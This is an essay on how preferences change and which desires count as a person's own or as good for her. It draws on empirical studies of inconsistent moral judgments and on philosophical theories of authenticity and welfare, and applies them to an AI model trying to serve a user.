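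These participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answers differ between two occasions more often than that. Someone who departs from her usual answer 6% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give different answers on two occasions about 11% of the time. At 20%, she would do so about 32% of the time.

As in the earlier study, participants were less consistent when the patients' scores were close. They were also less consistent when they weighed more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability reflects how people made their decisions and is not just "random noise". However, noise also has the most effect when scores are close, so the link between close scores and inconsistency doesn't rule it out.

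The researchers looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. The predictions tended to match less closely when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Some disagreement between models would appear even if nobody changed. Boerstler and colleagues showed this with simulated answers that always followed the same rules. Models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed only about 88% of the time, because each model was an approximation of the rules. Agreement was about 80% for models of the same real participant and about 74% for models of two different people. There is no obvious reason for fitting errors to increase with the time between sessions, so the weak trend that Keswani and colleagues found is better evidence of real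 drift than the disagreement itself.

They then divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | kept weighing many features in much the same way |
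| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | kept changing how much each feature counted |

These differences affected how well an AI system could predict people's choices. Models each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. The gap was five points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors than the individual models in every group.

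Predictions also became less accurate over time when the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, errors became more frequent as participants answered more questions after the training session. This increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions, and it was smaller in the other groups. The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients over a matter of days, so preferences might drift by a different amount in doctors, or in anyone over several years.

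### Which changes should count

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from experience and reflection, and ignore changes that come from fatigue, lapses of attention or other arbitrary causes. Their own results show how hard it is to apply this distinction. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. A system should follow their earlier answers if they were tired and their later answers if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the choices alone don't show which explanation is right, even over several sessions.

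Better statistics would not show why a person's answers changed. Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting shift as a change "for whatever reason". Suppose Mara says yes to a new job every month from June onwards. She may have learned that her firm will never promote her, long hours may have worn her down, or her partner may have pressed her until she gave in. The assistant itself might have caused the change. Her answers would be the same in each case. Existing technical methods do not avoid the problem either. Giving more weight to recent answers suits a legitimate change, and discounting noisy answers suits random variation, so a developer has to know which has occurred before choosing a method.

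One possible standard is that a change is legitimate if the person has learned something relevant. That fits Mara's discovery about promotions. But someone can mislead her with true facts by choosing which ones she hears. She could also change her mind for good reasons without learning any new fact, for example by realising that boredom bothers her more than she had admitted. And it can be hard to separate information from pressure. The three students who changed an answer only after hearing about the money pump had learned that their answers could make them lose points, but by then the experimenter had also become more insistent.

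Deliberation has similar problems. It can improve an answer, but the time spent on it is a poor measure of whether it did. In the kidney studies, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual view, probably because those decisions were hard. Mara could lie awake for hours talking herself into staying in a job she hates, or she might see her manager humiliate a colleague and know at once that she wants to leave.

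A third standard is stability, under which the assistant would trust whatever Mara keeps saying. This filters out passing moods, but stable answers can still contradict each other. The student in the transcribed interview chose the safe bet three times, priced the long shot higher three times, and said he was satisfied with both. In the kidney study, participants with stable answers also gave the least accurate scores for how much each feature had influenced them, although the difference was barely significant and two other comparisons found none. Mara has been uninterested in further study since childhood, possibly because of what adults told her then. An honest answer may well vary when the decision is close.

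Requiring all three would not be enough either. Suppose a colleague who wants Mara's job spends a year sending her true but one-sided reports about better jobs. Mara now has more information, thinks about it at length, and arrives at a settled wish to leave. If something is wrong with that change, it is how the colleague brought it about, which none of the three standards covers.

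## What makes a desire a person's own

Everything the colleague told Mara about other jobs was true, and by the end of the year she had good reasons to leave. Many people would still hesitate to say that her wish to leave is her own. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it. Some compare the wish with her other current desires and values, and others ask how she acquired it. Still others consider what the wish is for, or who has power over her.

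Much of this debate is about *autonomy*, a person's capacity to govern her own life, whereas authenticity is a property of a particular desire or preference. The two are close enough that Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, treats some theories of autonomy as theories of authenticity. He also uses "authentic" for preferences whose satisfaction makes a life go better, which adds a claim about welfare.

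### Wanting to want

People have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls such a wish a *second-order desire*. Some second-order desires have little to do with how a person wants to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

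Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his addiction and always fights it in vain. Another, whom he calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The last is delighted with his addiction and would restore the craving if it faded. In a literal sense, each craving belongs to the man who has it. But the unwilling addict sides with his wish to stop, which makes that wish more truly his own, and he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict has made his craving his own by wanting it to move him, although it would have moved him anyway.

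At midnight, Mara resembles the unwilling addict if she wants to act on her wish for sleep, and the wanton if she doesn't care which desire she acts on. Her attitude to study is harder to classify because it is the absence of a desire. If she is glad not to have that ambition, her indifference is her own, whatever adults told her when she was a child. If she has never thought about it, she is a wanton in this one respect, and Frankfurt's theory gives her assistant no basis for inferring what she wants.

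*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) objects that this account confuses which desires are a person's own with which desires should be. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink never moved her, but that desire may still be central to who she is.

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so it just adds another competing desire to the conflict. Being second-order doesn't explain why it should count as more the person's own, since she might not care which of her second-order desires wins. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress, arguing that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replies that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary.

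Watson's own theory depends on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles she would defend as part of a good life when calm and honest with herself. She acts freely when those values determine what she does. Hunger, anger and her upbringing can all move her independently of her values. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that she has no reason to stay married.

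This fits one version of Mara well. If she calmly judges that a course would be worth taking but still feels that study is not for her, the feeling is left over from her upbringing and does not express her values. But the adults who raised her may have instilled the judgment too. Watson points out that nobody can step outside all her values at once, since she can only criticise some of them by relying on others. That explains why a person's values have authority for her, but not why they should keep it when someone else instilled them for bad reasons. People also sometimes seem most themselves when they follow a passion against their better judgment. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) cites a later essay by Watson, among others, for this idea.

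Frankfurt answered Watson in the 1980s. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt accepted part of the criticism and tried to explain more clearly how a person identifies with a desire. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his new answer was that she does so by making a decision. Similarly, someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but she can reasonably stop once she decides that no more checking is warranted, even if she isn't certain that another check would agree.

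The comparison is a good answer to the charge that stopping is arbitrary. But a sum has a correct total, so a person has some idea of when she has checked it enough. It is less clear what Mara would be checking if she decided that her indifference to study was her own. Frankfurt later replaced the idea of a decision with satisfaction, by which he meant roughly that a person has no inclination to change her condition. Peeters thinks that both versions stop the regress but that neither sufficiently explains what makes someone a person. Scanlon thinks Frankfurt's subject changed over the years, from which desires a person owns to an ideal of psychic health. Mara could be perfectly satisfied with her indifference to study, but she would probably also be satisfied with it if the adults had succeeded in persuading her.

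### How the desire came about

The philosopher John Christman argued that to tell whether a desire is a person's own, one has to look at its history. The main question is whether she would object to the desire if she could see how it arose. Colburn sets out Christman's 1993 version, which has four conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted if she had been aware of it. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that limited her ability to reflect. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Fourth, she has no obvious conflicts of desire now that significantly affect her behavior.

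Mara was a child when adults told her that study was not for people like her, and she could hardly have weighed up what they said. On Christman's test, that counts against her indifference to study being her own. But children acquire almost all their attitudes this way, so the test has to rely on what she would have thought if she had been able to reflect. The hardest case for the test is one in which Mara looks back as an adult and agrees with what she was told. She may be reasoning clearly, but she is judging her upbringing by standards she learned from it.

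Colburn thinks that Christman's conditions may give the right verdicts but do not explain why history matters. His explanation is that people's views about what is important to them have a special authority, which those views lose when people are wrong about why they want something. He calls an explanation of a preference *covert* if it is necessarily hidden from the person, meaning that it could not be the true explanation if she believed it. On his account, a preference is inauthentic if and only if it has a covert explanation.

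A desire can be a person's own even if they don't know what caused it. Colburn imagines waking up wanting to climb Ben Nevis, unaware that a photograph he saw the week before gave him the desire. He would probably still want to climb it after finding out. He contrasts this with a well-known story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. (The marketing researcher behind the story later admitted faking the evidence.) An audience member who learned of this might lose her desire for ice cream. She might keep it because she had other reasons to want some, in which case the advertisement was not the real explanation. Or she might be unable to get rid of the desire and come to see it as an unwanted craving.

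One of Colburn's examples closely resembles Mara's case. A working-class student says he doesn't want to go to university because there is no point in learning for its own sake, but his teachers can see that the real cause is his parents' lack of ambition. Suppose the assistant suggests to Mara that she avoids study because of what adults told her. If she then becomes curious about courses, her earlier indifference was probably inauthentic. If she says she once took an evening class and hated it, the adults may have had little to do with her indifference.

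Mara could also answer, "Yes, that is exactly why, and I still don't want to study." Her preference would then count as authentic, because the explanation is in the open. Colburn accepts a similar result for subliminal advertising, saying that some unusual people might keep a desire after discovering how it was produced, and that it would be authentic. His test would therefore count a person's desire as authentic even if her upbringing had shaped her so thoroughly that learning about it changed nothing. The test is also difficult to use, because an assistant might be wrong about Mara's childhood, and a convincing but false story could make her disown a preference that was her own.

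### What the desire is for, and who has power

All the accounts so far are *procedural*, meaning that any desire can count as a person's own if it stands in the right relation to her or has the right history. *Substantive* accounts also limit what she can want or believe. Mogensen mentions a mild form, in which an autonomous person must be reasonably good at recognising what matters and responding to it. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar defended a more demanding form in 2000, arguing that preferences shaped by oppressive norms, such as false ideas about women's worth, are not autonomous however carefully a woman has reflected on them.

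If Mara is indifferent because she believes that people like her do not belong in a classroom, her indifference would fail this kind of test, even if she endorses that belief and knows where it came from. Indifference that came simply from being bored by lectures would pass.

On *relational* accounts, a person's autonomy consists partly in her relationships. On the strongest of these, which Marina Oshana has defended, a slave is not autonomous, however contented she is and however she came by her desires, because other people control how she lives. Nobody could stop Mara from enrolling, so on this account her upbringing may matter less than her present freedom. But she would be less autonomous if a boss or partner could punish her for enrolling.

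In weaker relational accounts, the claim is only that people need others to work out what they want. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives the example of a mother whose son wants to be a cancer doctor. She asks him how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Her question influences him, but it also helps him find out whether the ambition suits him.

A woman who enters a convent and takes a vow of obedience is a difficult case for the stronger accounts. She may understand what she is giving up and have other good options. Denying that the choice is hers seems disrespectful, but a rule that exempts her must explain how she differs from a wife who devotes herself to obeying her husband. Colburn has a more general worry about tests based on content. If a preference counts as authentic only when it is for something worthwhile, the theory of what is worthwhile decides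 by itself which preferences are authentic, and asking people what they want becomes unnecessary.

### Sour grapes and sensible bargains

These accounts differ on adaptive preferences because a person can fully accept desires that she formed in response to bad options. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. The fox changes its opinion because the grapes are out of reach, but it believes it is judging their taste. Elster describes such changes as happening "behind the back" of the person whose preferences change, and Colburn tries to make that phrase precise with the idea of a covert explanation.

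Elster contrasts sour grapes with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately reshapes what she wants. Suppose Mara could not afford a degree at eighteen, so she decided to stop longing for one and put her energy into learning a trade. Her options shaped this preference too, but she knows they did and can say so. Colburn considers character planning generally harmless. If injustice limited her options, he thinks there is still something to object to, but it is not the authenticity of her preference.

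In ordinary learning, by contrast, Mara tries a course, finds it dull, and so discovers something about the course or about herself. Elster suggested telling learning from adaptation by what happens when the lost option comes back. Someone who has learned that she dislikes lectures will still dislike them when they are free, whereas someone with sour grapes may become interested again. An assistant could test for this by mentioning a course that Mara could afford and attend. But a lack of interest would be weak evidence of learning, since discouragement built up over decades can outlast the obstacle that caused it.

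Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use adaptive preferences to criticise measuring how well people live by how satisfied they say they are. By this measure, people who have learned to expect little may appear to be doing fine. Nussbaum wrote about poor women in India, some of whom had accepted being paid less than men as the way things were. She and Sen therefore want governments to consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get an education or live in good health. They can argue this without deciding whether each woman's preference is her own, because they need only claim that her satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

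The philosopher Serene Khader objects that people are often too quick to infer from a woman's adaptive preference that her capacity to choose is damaged. A girl might leave school to marry because an unmarried woman in her village has no income and no protection. She may value education highly and still put security first. Her preference is adaptive in the broad sense because bad options shaped it, but she has made a sensible bargain and may understand her situation better than the people who want to help her.

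Something similar could be true of Mara. At sixteen, she may have gone to work because her family needed the money, and she may have told people ever since that she isn't interested in study because that is easier than explaining. In that case, an assistant that tried to repair her confidence would be patronising and useless, but information about grants might help her. If she instead has sour grapes, she will probably ignore it, because she doesn't think money is what stops her.

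Khader still thinks some adaptive preferences deserve concern, namely those that people form in bad conditions, that conflict with their basic flourishing, and that they would probably give up in better conditions. Her definition avoids labelling deprived people as incapable of choosing, but it requires some account of flourishing. Colburn's worry about content-based tests is less of a problem for her because she is identifying preferences that give us reason to offer people better options, not trying to say which desires are a person's own.

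### When someone manipulates the endorsement too

Mara's colleague could also get her to approve of wanting to leave, for example by praising ambitious people until she takes pride in being one. On some accounts but not others, whether the desire is her own depends on whether she would still want to leave after finding out what he did.

| Account | She would drop the wish if she knew | She would keep it and thank him |
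|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | her own until she finds out | her own |
| Watson | her own while she judges that leaving is best | her own |
| Christman | not her own, since she would have resisted | not her own if he limited her ability to reflect |
| Colburn | not her own | her own |
| Substantive | depends on the beliefs and norms behind the wish | the same |
| Strong relational | depends on how far others control her life | the same |

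Frankfurt seems willing to accept the verdicts in his column of the table. In a footnote, he supposes that someone has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and says that both men may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch that would turn on the same light. But the manipulator in that example produces only the craving. The same verdict is harder to accept when the manipulator also produces the endorsement, because the endorsement was supposed to make the craving the addict's own.

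Colburn's account handles ordinary deception better. A hypnotized victim wants to give her money to a cult and doesn't know what caused the desire, so the explanation is covert. The account is less helpful when the victim keeps the desire even after learning exactly how the manipulator produced it. Christman's second condition can count such a desire as inauthentic, but only if the manipulator limited the victim's ability to reflect. It is unclear whether a year of true but one-sided reports limited Mara's ability, because she reflected a great deal, but on evidence that someone else had selected.

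Mogensen describes another condition for cases like these, from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A person lacks autonomy if her actions depend on values that she cannot shed and that she acquired through a process that bypassed her control over her own mind. This rules out values instilled by a brain implant or a skilled hypnotist, even if the victim is grateful afterwards. It fits Mara's colleague less well, because he influenced her through her reasoning and left her able to change her mind. His influence is probably better described as a failure to treat her fairly as a reasoner. One could condemn it for that reason and still accept that the wish to leave is now hers if she knows everything and still has it.

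### Recommendation systems

Brown applies some of these ideas to the systems that choose what people see on social media. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions and concentrates on two. The first, which he takes from Frankfurt, is *volitional alignment*, or acting on the desires one reflectively endorses. The second is *self-understanding*, which matters because people can't follow those desires without knowing what they are. For example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may not realise she would rather be a painter until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

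Brown argues that current systems work against volitional alignment by design, because they rely mainly on behaviour. He quotes a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and probable clickbait or low-quality news loses points. The formula doesn't account for whether the user wants to be the kind of person who watches the content it scores. A twelve-second pause at a video, like Mara's nights, has several possible explanations, and the user may even have hated what he watched.

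But a system that cannot tell which desires Mara endorses does not necessarily frustrate them, because on many evenings she may click on what she endorses. Brown's claim is more convincing for people who already struggle with self-control, and researchers would need to measure how large the effect is.

Brown is more optimistic about self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices a lot of LGBTQ+ content in his feed and begins to think about a side of himself that he had let fade. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, has described realising that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify recommended more and more similar material. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who learn about themselves from algorithms stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that this applies only to people who defer to the algorithm without thinking. Hao and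 House treated the recommendations as a reason to think about their sexuality.

However, the question can rest on a mistaken belief about why the system chose the content. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family, but the system chose the content because of the neighbourhood where she lives. If Mara started to see advertisements for evening courses, she might likewise think the system had detected a hidden ambition, when it had only used her postcode. Brown therefore wants systems to explain their recommendations, including what "users like you" means.

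Brown also wants users to have more control, through surveys, a choice of feeds or a recommender they can talk to. He acknowledges that many people ignore the controls they already have, and that someone who asks only for what she knows she likes may never see anything that makes her question it. Mara, for example, would not ask for videos about going back to study. He suggests that the system could tell users which groups they resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups watch.

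Watson's objection to Frankfurt also matters here. Hao's wish to explore his bisexuality developed while he was looking at his feed, and Brown reasonably describes this as self-discovery because the attraction was there before. But a feed could also lead someone to approve of whatever she already clicks on. Her second-order desires would then match her behaviour better, and we could not tell from volitional alignment alone whether she had discovered something about herself or had simply got used to the feed.

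### If every desire has an outside cause

A sceptic might say that none of these distinctions is real. Mara did not choose her parents, her schooling or her temperament, and everything she now wants comes from them and from what has happened to her since. If outside causes make a desire inauthentic, then all desires are inauthentic, and the word can't be used to tell some desires from others.

Colburn agrees that outside causes cannot determine whether a desire is a person's own. He wants to hear more Handel because hearing Handel affected him, and the desire would be no less his own if a friend had lent him the CD hoping to get him hooked. A desire without causes would not be more a person's own either. Watson points out that a kleptomaniac's urges to steal might arise at random and still be compulsive, because they move him independently of what he values.

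The best reply to the sceptic is that some causes leave a person able to understand and assess what she wants, while others work only if she doesn't understand them. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, makes a related point about psychoanalysis. When people say that successful treatment restores a patient's freedom, they mean that conscious purposes now explain behaviour that only unconscious ones explained before. They don't mean that the treatment has removed the patient from the chain of causes. Strawson also notes that children become responsible only gradually, so a distinction can be real even if it has no sharp boundary.

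A more difficult sceptical objection is that philosophers' judgments about authenticity may only express moral approval. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research on how people decide which desires belong to someone's "true self". When a person rejects one of her own desires, people tend to think it is part of her true self if it is a desire to do something good, but not if it is a desire to do something bad. Philosophers may make the same mistake. Mara's friends might call her indifference to study inauthentic mainly because they think education is good, and never wonder whether her love of gardening came from her parents.

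This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about the true self, a notion that Colburn independently rejects as either circular or mysterious. It is a weaker objection to tests that someone can apply without first approving of the desire. For example, there is an answer to whether Mara would still be indifferent to study if she knew why she was indifferent, even if it is hard to find, and it doesn't depend on whether study is good for her. The sceptic can fairly add that such tests disagree and that no single property called authenticity underlies them all. But a craving that someone hates differs from a wish that would vanish if she knew its origin, and both differ from a bargain she made knowingly. Although all three have outside causes, an assistant that treated them alike would misunderstand people with at least two of them.

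## Which desires count towards welfare

Mara might want a job wholeheartedly, understand exactly why she wants it, and still be miserable within a month of starting. Her desire would be authentic on almost any account, but fulfilling it would not have benefited her. An assistant built to benefit her therefore has to know which of her desires matter to her welfare, as well as which are authentic.

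On the *simple desire theory*, all desires count towards welfare. A person's life goes better the more she gets of what she wants. Fumagalli explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) that a preference is satisfied if what the person prefers actually happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. According to Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), the theory's main attraction is that a person's good depends on something in herself. If it didn't, one would have to explain why she should take an interest in it.

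### Mistaken desires

People often want things because they are wrong about the facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage is doomed.

*Informed-desire theories* count only what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings those facts to mind, and only the desires that survive count. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that aversion. But we could still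 ask whether the therapy had corrected a mistake or only worn down an attachment he had reason to keep.

Even perfect information creates a difficulty, because a Mara who knew everything would not want to read a course prospectus or talk to a careers adviser, though both might be good for the actual Mara. Railton (1986) therefore turned the fully informed self into an adviser. In a passage from *Moral Realism* quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines giving a person complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends. On this view, what is good for the person is what this adviser would want his ordinary self to want, if he were in that self's position.

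*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) illustrates Railton's analysis with his example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want those instead. The actual Lonnie might also drink clear liquids by chance, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he is ill. Railton takes this as evidence that people's interests can shape their desires through experience.

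### Problems with the ideal adviser

Lonnie's adviser needs to know some medicine. To tell Mara whether to study, her adviser would also need to know what it would be like to live each of the lives open to her. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of the argument, distinguishes the ways an adviser might get this knowledge.

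Suppose Mara could live as a scholar or as a gardener who has never thought about university. If living a life is the only way to learn some of what it is like, an adviser who merely reads about both will lack information. If Mara lives as a scholar first, she brings her memories of scholarship to the gardener's life, so it is no longer the life she was supposed to judge. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she might rank them differently at different times, and no single viewpoint contains everything she would need to decide which ranking is right. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that full information removes limitations that help to shape how people value things.

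Gwern collects several replies. Stephen Campbell likens judging lives to ranking flavours of ice cream, which can be done accurately without perfect precision. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could know what a life is like without judging it from the inside. Gwern himself replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, and no way of judging lives could meet that standard. These replies work well when one life is much better than the other. But if scholarship and gardening would suit Mara about equally well, small errors could determine which one the adviser recommends.

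Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that the adviser would have any authority. A person might not recognise the judgments of her fully informed self as ones she should follow. Mara's adviser would have experienced so many lives that she might be bored by Mara's worries about her colleagues. Loeb also doubts that the motives of someone so different could determine what is good for the actual person.

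Rosati adds that people have ideals about who they want to become, which can conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser can start from them too. This answers the objection that the theory ignores ideals, but it doesn't show that Mara should defer to an adviser whose own ideals have changed in light of everything the adviser has learned.

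Zhuang raises a different problem with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If we can predict the adviser's recommendation only by already knowing that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we predict it from David's present tastes, we make his good depend on those tastes, which Railton wanted to avoid, and we overlook people who would love music but have never heard any. If we predict it from the adviser's tastes, we may send David to a concert that he won't enjoy.

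Railton can answer some of this. The adviser's recommendation could define what is good for David even if nobody else knew what it was. The adviser also chooses for David as he is, so the adviser would take David's boredom into account. But if attending would change David's tastes, the adviser still has to decide whether to judge the evening by the old tastes or the new ones.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also points out that the adviser can't reasonably want Mara to want something unless she could rationally come to want it, which depends on what the adviser could communicate to her. If no description could convey the pleasure of scholarship to someone who has never experienced it, the adviser might have to leave scholarship out of the recommendation, however much good it would do her.

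The philosopher David Enoch asks why desire theorists should idealise at all, using a comparison with a watch that Gwern's outline quotes. We want a watch to have a charged battery because its reading is supposed to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if Mara's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear what her corrected desires are supposed to match. One possible answer is that the woman in Sobel's example wants the marriage she imagines, and information only directs that desire at the marriage she would actually have. This justifies telling her the facts about her sweetheart, but an adviser with unlimited mental powers is harder to justify this way.

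### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli agrees that theories based on such *ideal preferences* are untenable. He defends theories based on *informed preferences*, which he defines as preferences a person can form from accurate information and considered judgment about her options and circumstances. Informed preferences can be partly inconsistent and less than fully informed, and how much she must know depends on the choice. To choose a bedtime, Mara needs to know how she feels after five hours' sleep, but not what it is like to live as a monk. Fumagalli sets aside Sobel's, Rosati's and Loeb's objections because those objections concern ideal preferences, and he answers five others.

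Economists such as Robert Sugden object that the theory assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent person inside Mara whose wishes her mistakes hide. Psychology gives no general reason to believe in such an agent. Fumagalli replies that we can test a preference for accuracy and consistency without assuming anything about the mental process behind it. He adds that preferences that pass these tests tend to serve people better, since circular preferences, for example, leave someone open to a money pump. This is a good reply to Sugden, but the tests can only rule preferences out, so they cannot supply a view about changing jobs if Mara has not formed one.

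Others object that nobody could work out a person's informed preferences, because there is usually more than one way to make conflicting preferences consistent. Fumagalli answers that most people's preferences are consistent enough for researchers to infer informed ones from them, and that other evidence can help, such as eye-tracking data on whether someone looked at all the options. When doubt remains, researchers can estimate a range, such as the least and the most that someone would pay for something. A range is less useful for a yes-or-no decision. If Mara is present-biased, she isn't wrong about any facts, so better information about the next day may not settle which preference to follow.

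Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman question whether wanting something can make it good for a person, even when the desire is well informed. Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferences are only evidence of welfare. They think that if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them, whatever welfare turns out to be. Fumagalli replies that people often fail to meet those conditions, as Hausman admits, and that we need some theory of welfare to tell whether the evidence is reliable. Fumagalli also argues that every theory of welfare has disputed cases.

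These replies show that the evidential view has limits, but they don't show that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Fumagalli's claim that people with informed preferences tend to do better would also be true if informed preferences were merely good evidence of welfare.

The fourth objection is that researchers use "preference" to mean several things, including patterns of choice and mental attitudes. Fumagalli thinks different meanings can suit different purposes. That may be acceptable in economic modelling, but the verdict on Mara's nights depends on whether we go by her choices or her overall judgment.

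The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that people form preferences by reasoning from more basic desires, and that these desires should be the measure of welfare. Fumagalli replies that basic desires can be vague, and that philosophers who favour them disagree about which ones count. He also points out that someone's reasoning can start from a desire that she should revise. He is right that switching from preferences to desires doesn't settle which desires matter.

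### Wanting something without being drawn to it

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined telling someone that he was about to make her life go better, and then injecting her with an addictive drug. Every morning she will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit has given her a lifetime supply. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, he has made her life go better, which he thought implausible. More information wouldn't remove the problem, because she already knows what the drug does.

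Parfit suggested that a desire theory could count *global* desires, which concern a person's life as a whole. The addict may prefer a life without the drug, even if it contains fewer satisfied desires. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, objects that this brings back another problem. In his example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers, which is the outcome he most prefers but plainly not the best one for him.

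Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, which fits the view of desire as a disposition to act, a person's strongest desire is for the option she would choose. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, she wants something if it appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who describes longing for a walk in the country but going, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. He chose the visit freely, so he wanted it more in the behavioural sense, though he didn't want it at all in the genuine-attraction sense. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to welfare.

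This gives two possible verdicts on Parfit's addict. If the drug has no appeal for her and she just finds herself taking it, the injections do her no good. If she looks forward to them and likes how they make her feel, Heathwood accepts that she benefits, even if she wishes she weren't addicted. He thinks the drug, with unlimited supplies and no side effects, is more like a new food or hobby than an ordinary addiction. Her wish to be free of the addiction could count against that benefit if being an addict repels her. But Heathwood doesn't require desires to be autonomous, so on his view a craving can be inauthentic by every test and still add to welfare.

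Mara's videos could be like either version of the drug. Suppose the units in the earlier example, where she loses 4 by switching off at midnight and gains 6 the next day, measure how strongly she is attracted to what she gets. If the videos delight her, watching is better for her that night, but switching off leaves her 2 units better off over the two days. If none of the videos appeals to her and she watches only because each one starts by itself, she loses nothing by switching off and gains all 6 units.

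Her wish to sleep is ambiguous too. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month fighting constant cravings because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. He never smokes, so at every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but the month is miserable. If he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, quitting has done him no good. Mara may want sleep only in this dutiful way, in which case the benefit of going to bed comes the next day. Or she may be longing to sleep while the video plays. An assistant that hears her say each morning that she wanted to sleep can't tell which she means.

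Heathwood rejects idealisation altogether. His earlier argument, which Fumagalli cites, is that satisfying a mistaken desire can frustrate other, weightier ones. The woman who marries her sweetheart gets one thing she wanted, then years of unhappiness she doesn't want, so even a theory based on actual desires can count the marriage as bad for her. Such a theory can also count further study as good for Mara, if she would come to love it, by comparing her whole life with study to her whole life without it.

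Heathwood admits that attraction is harder to observe than choice, but he points out that making welfare easier to measure doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. He also accepts that if a being pursued goals without being attracted to any of them, it would gain nothing by achieving them. He compares such a being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could win without benefiting from it.

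### Pleasure and objective goods

*Hedonism* is the view that a person's welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. If it is right, Mara's assistant should find out how she feels, both while she watches and during the following day. In practice this would often give the same results as Heathwood's theory, since people usually enjoy getting what attracts them. Heathwood even thinks that taking pleasure in something is being attracted to it while believing that one has it. The two theories differ when someone's beliefs are false. If Mara wants her friends to like her and they only pretend to, she may feel just as good as if they did, but she isn't getting what she wants. The best-known objection to hedonism relies on the same difference. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, so that they could feel as if they had what they wanted without having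 it.

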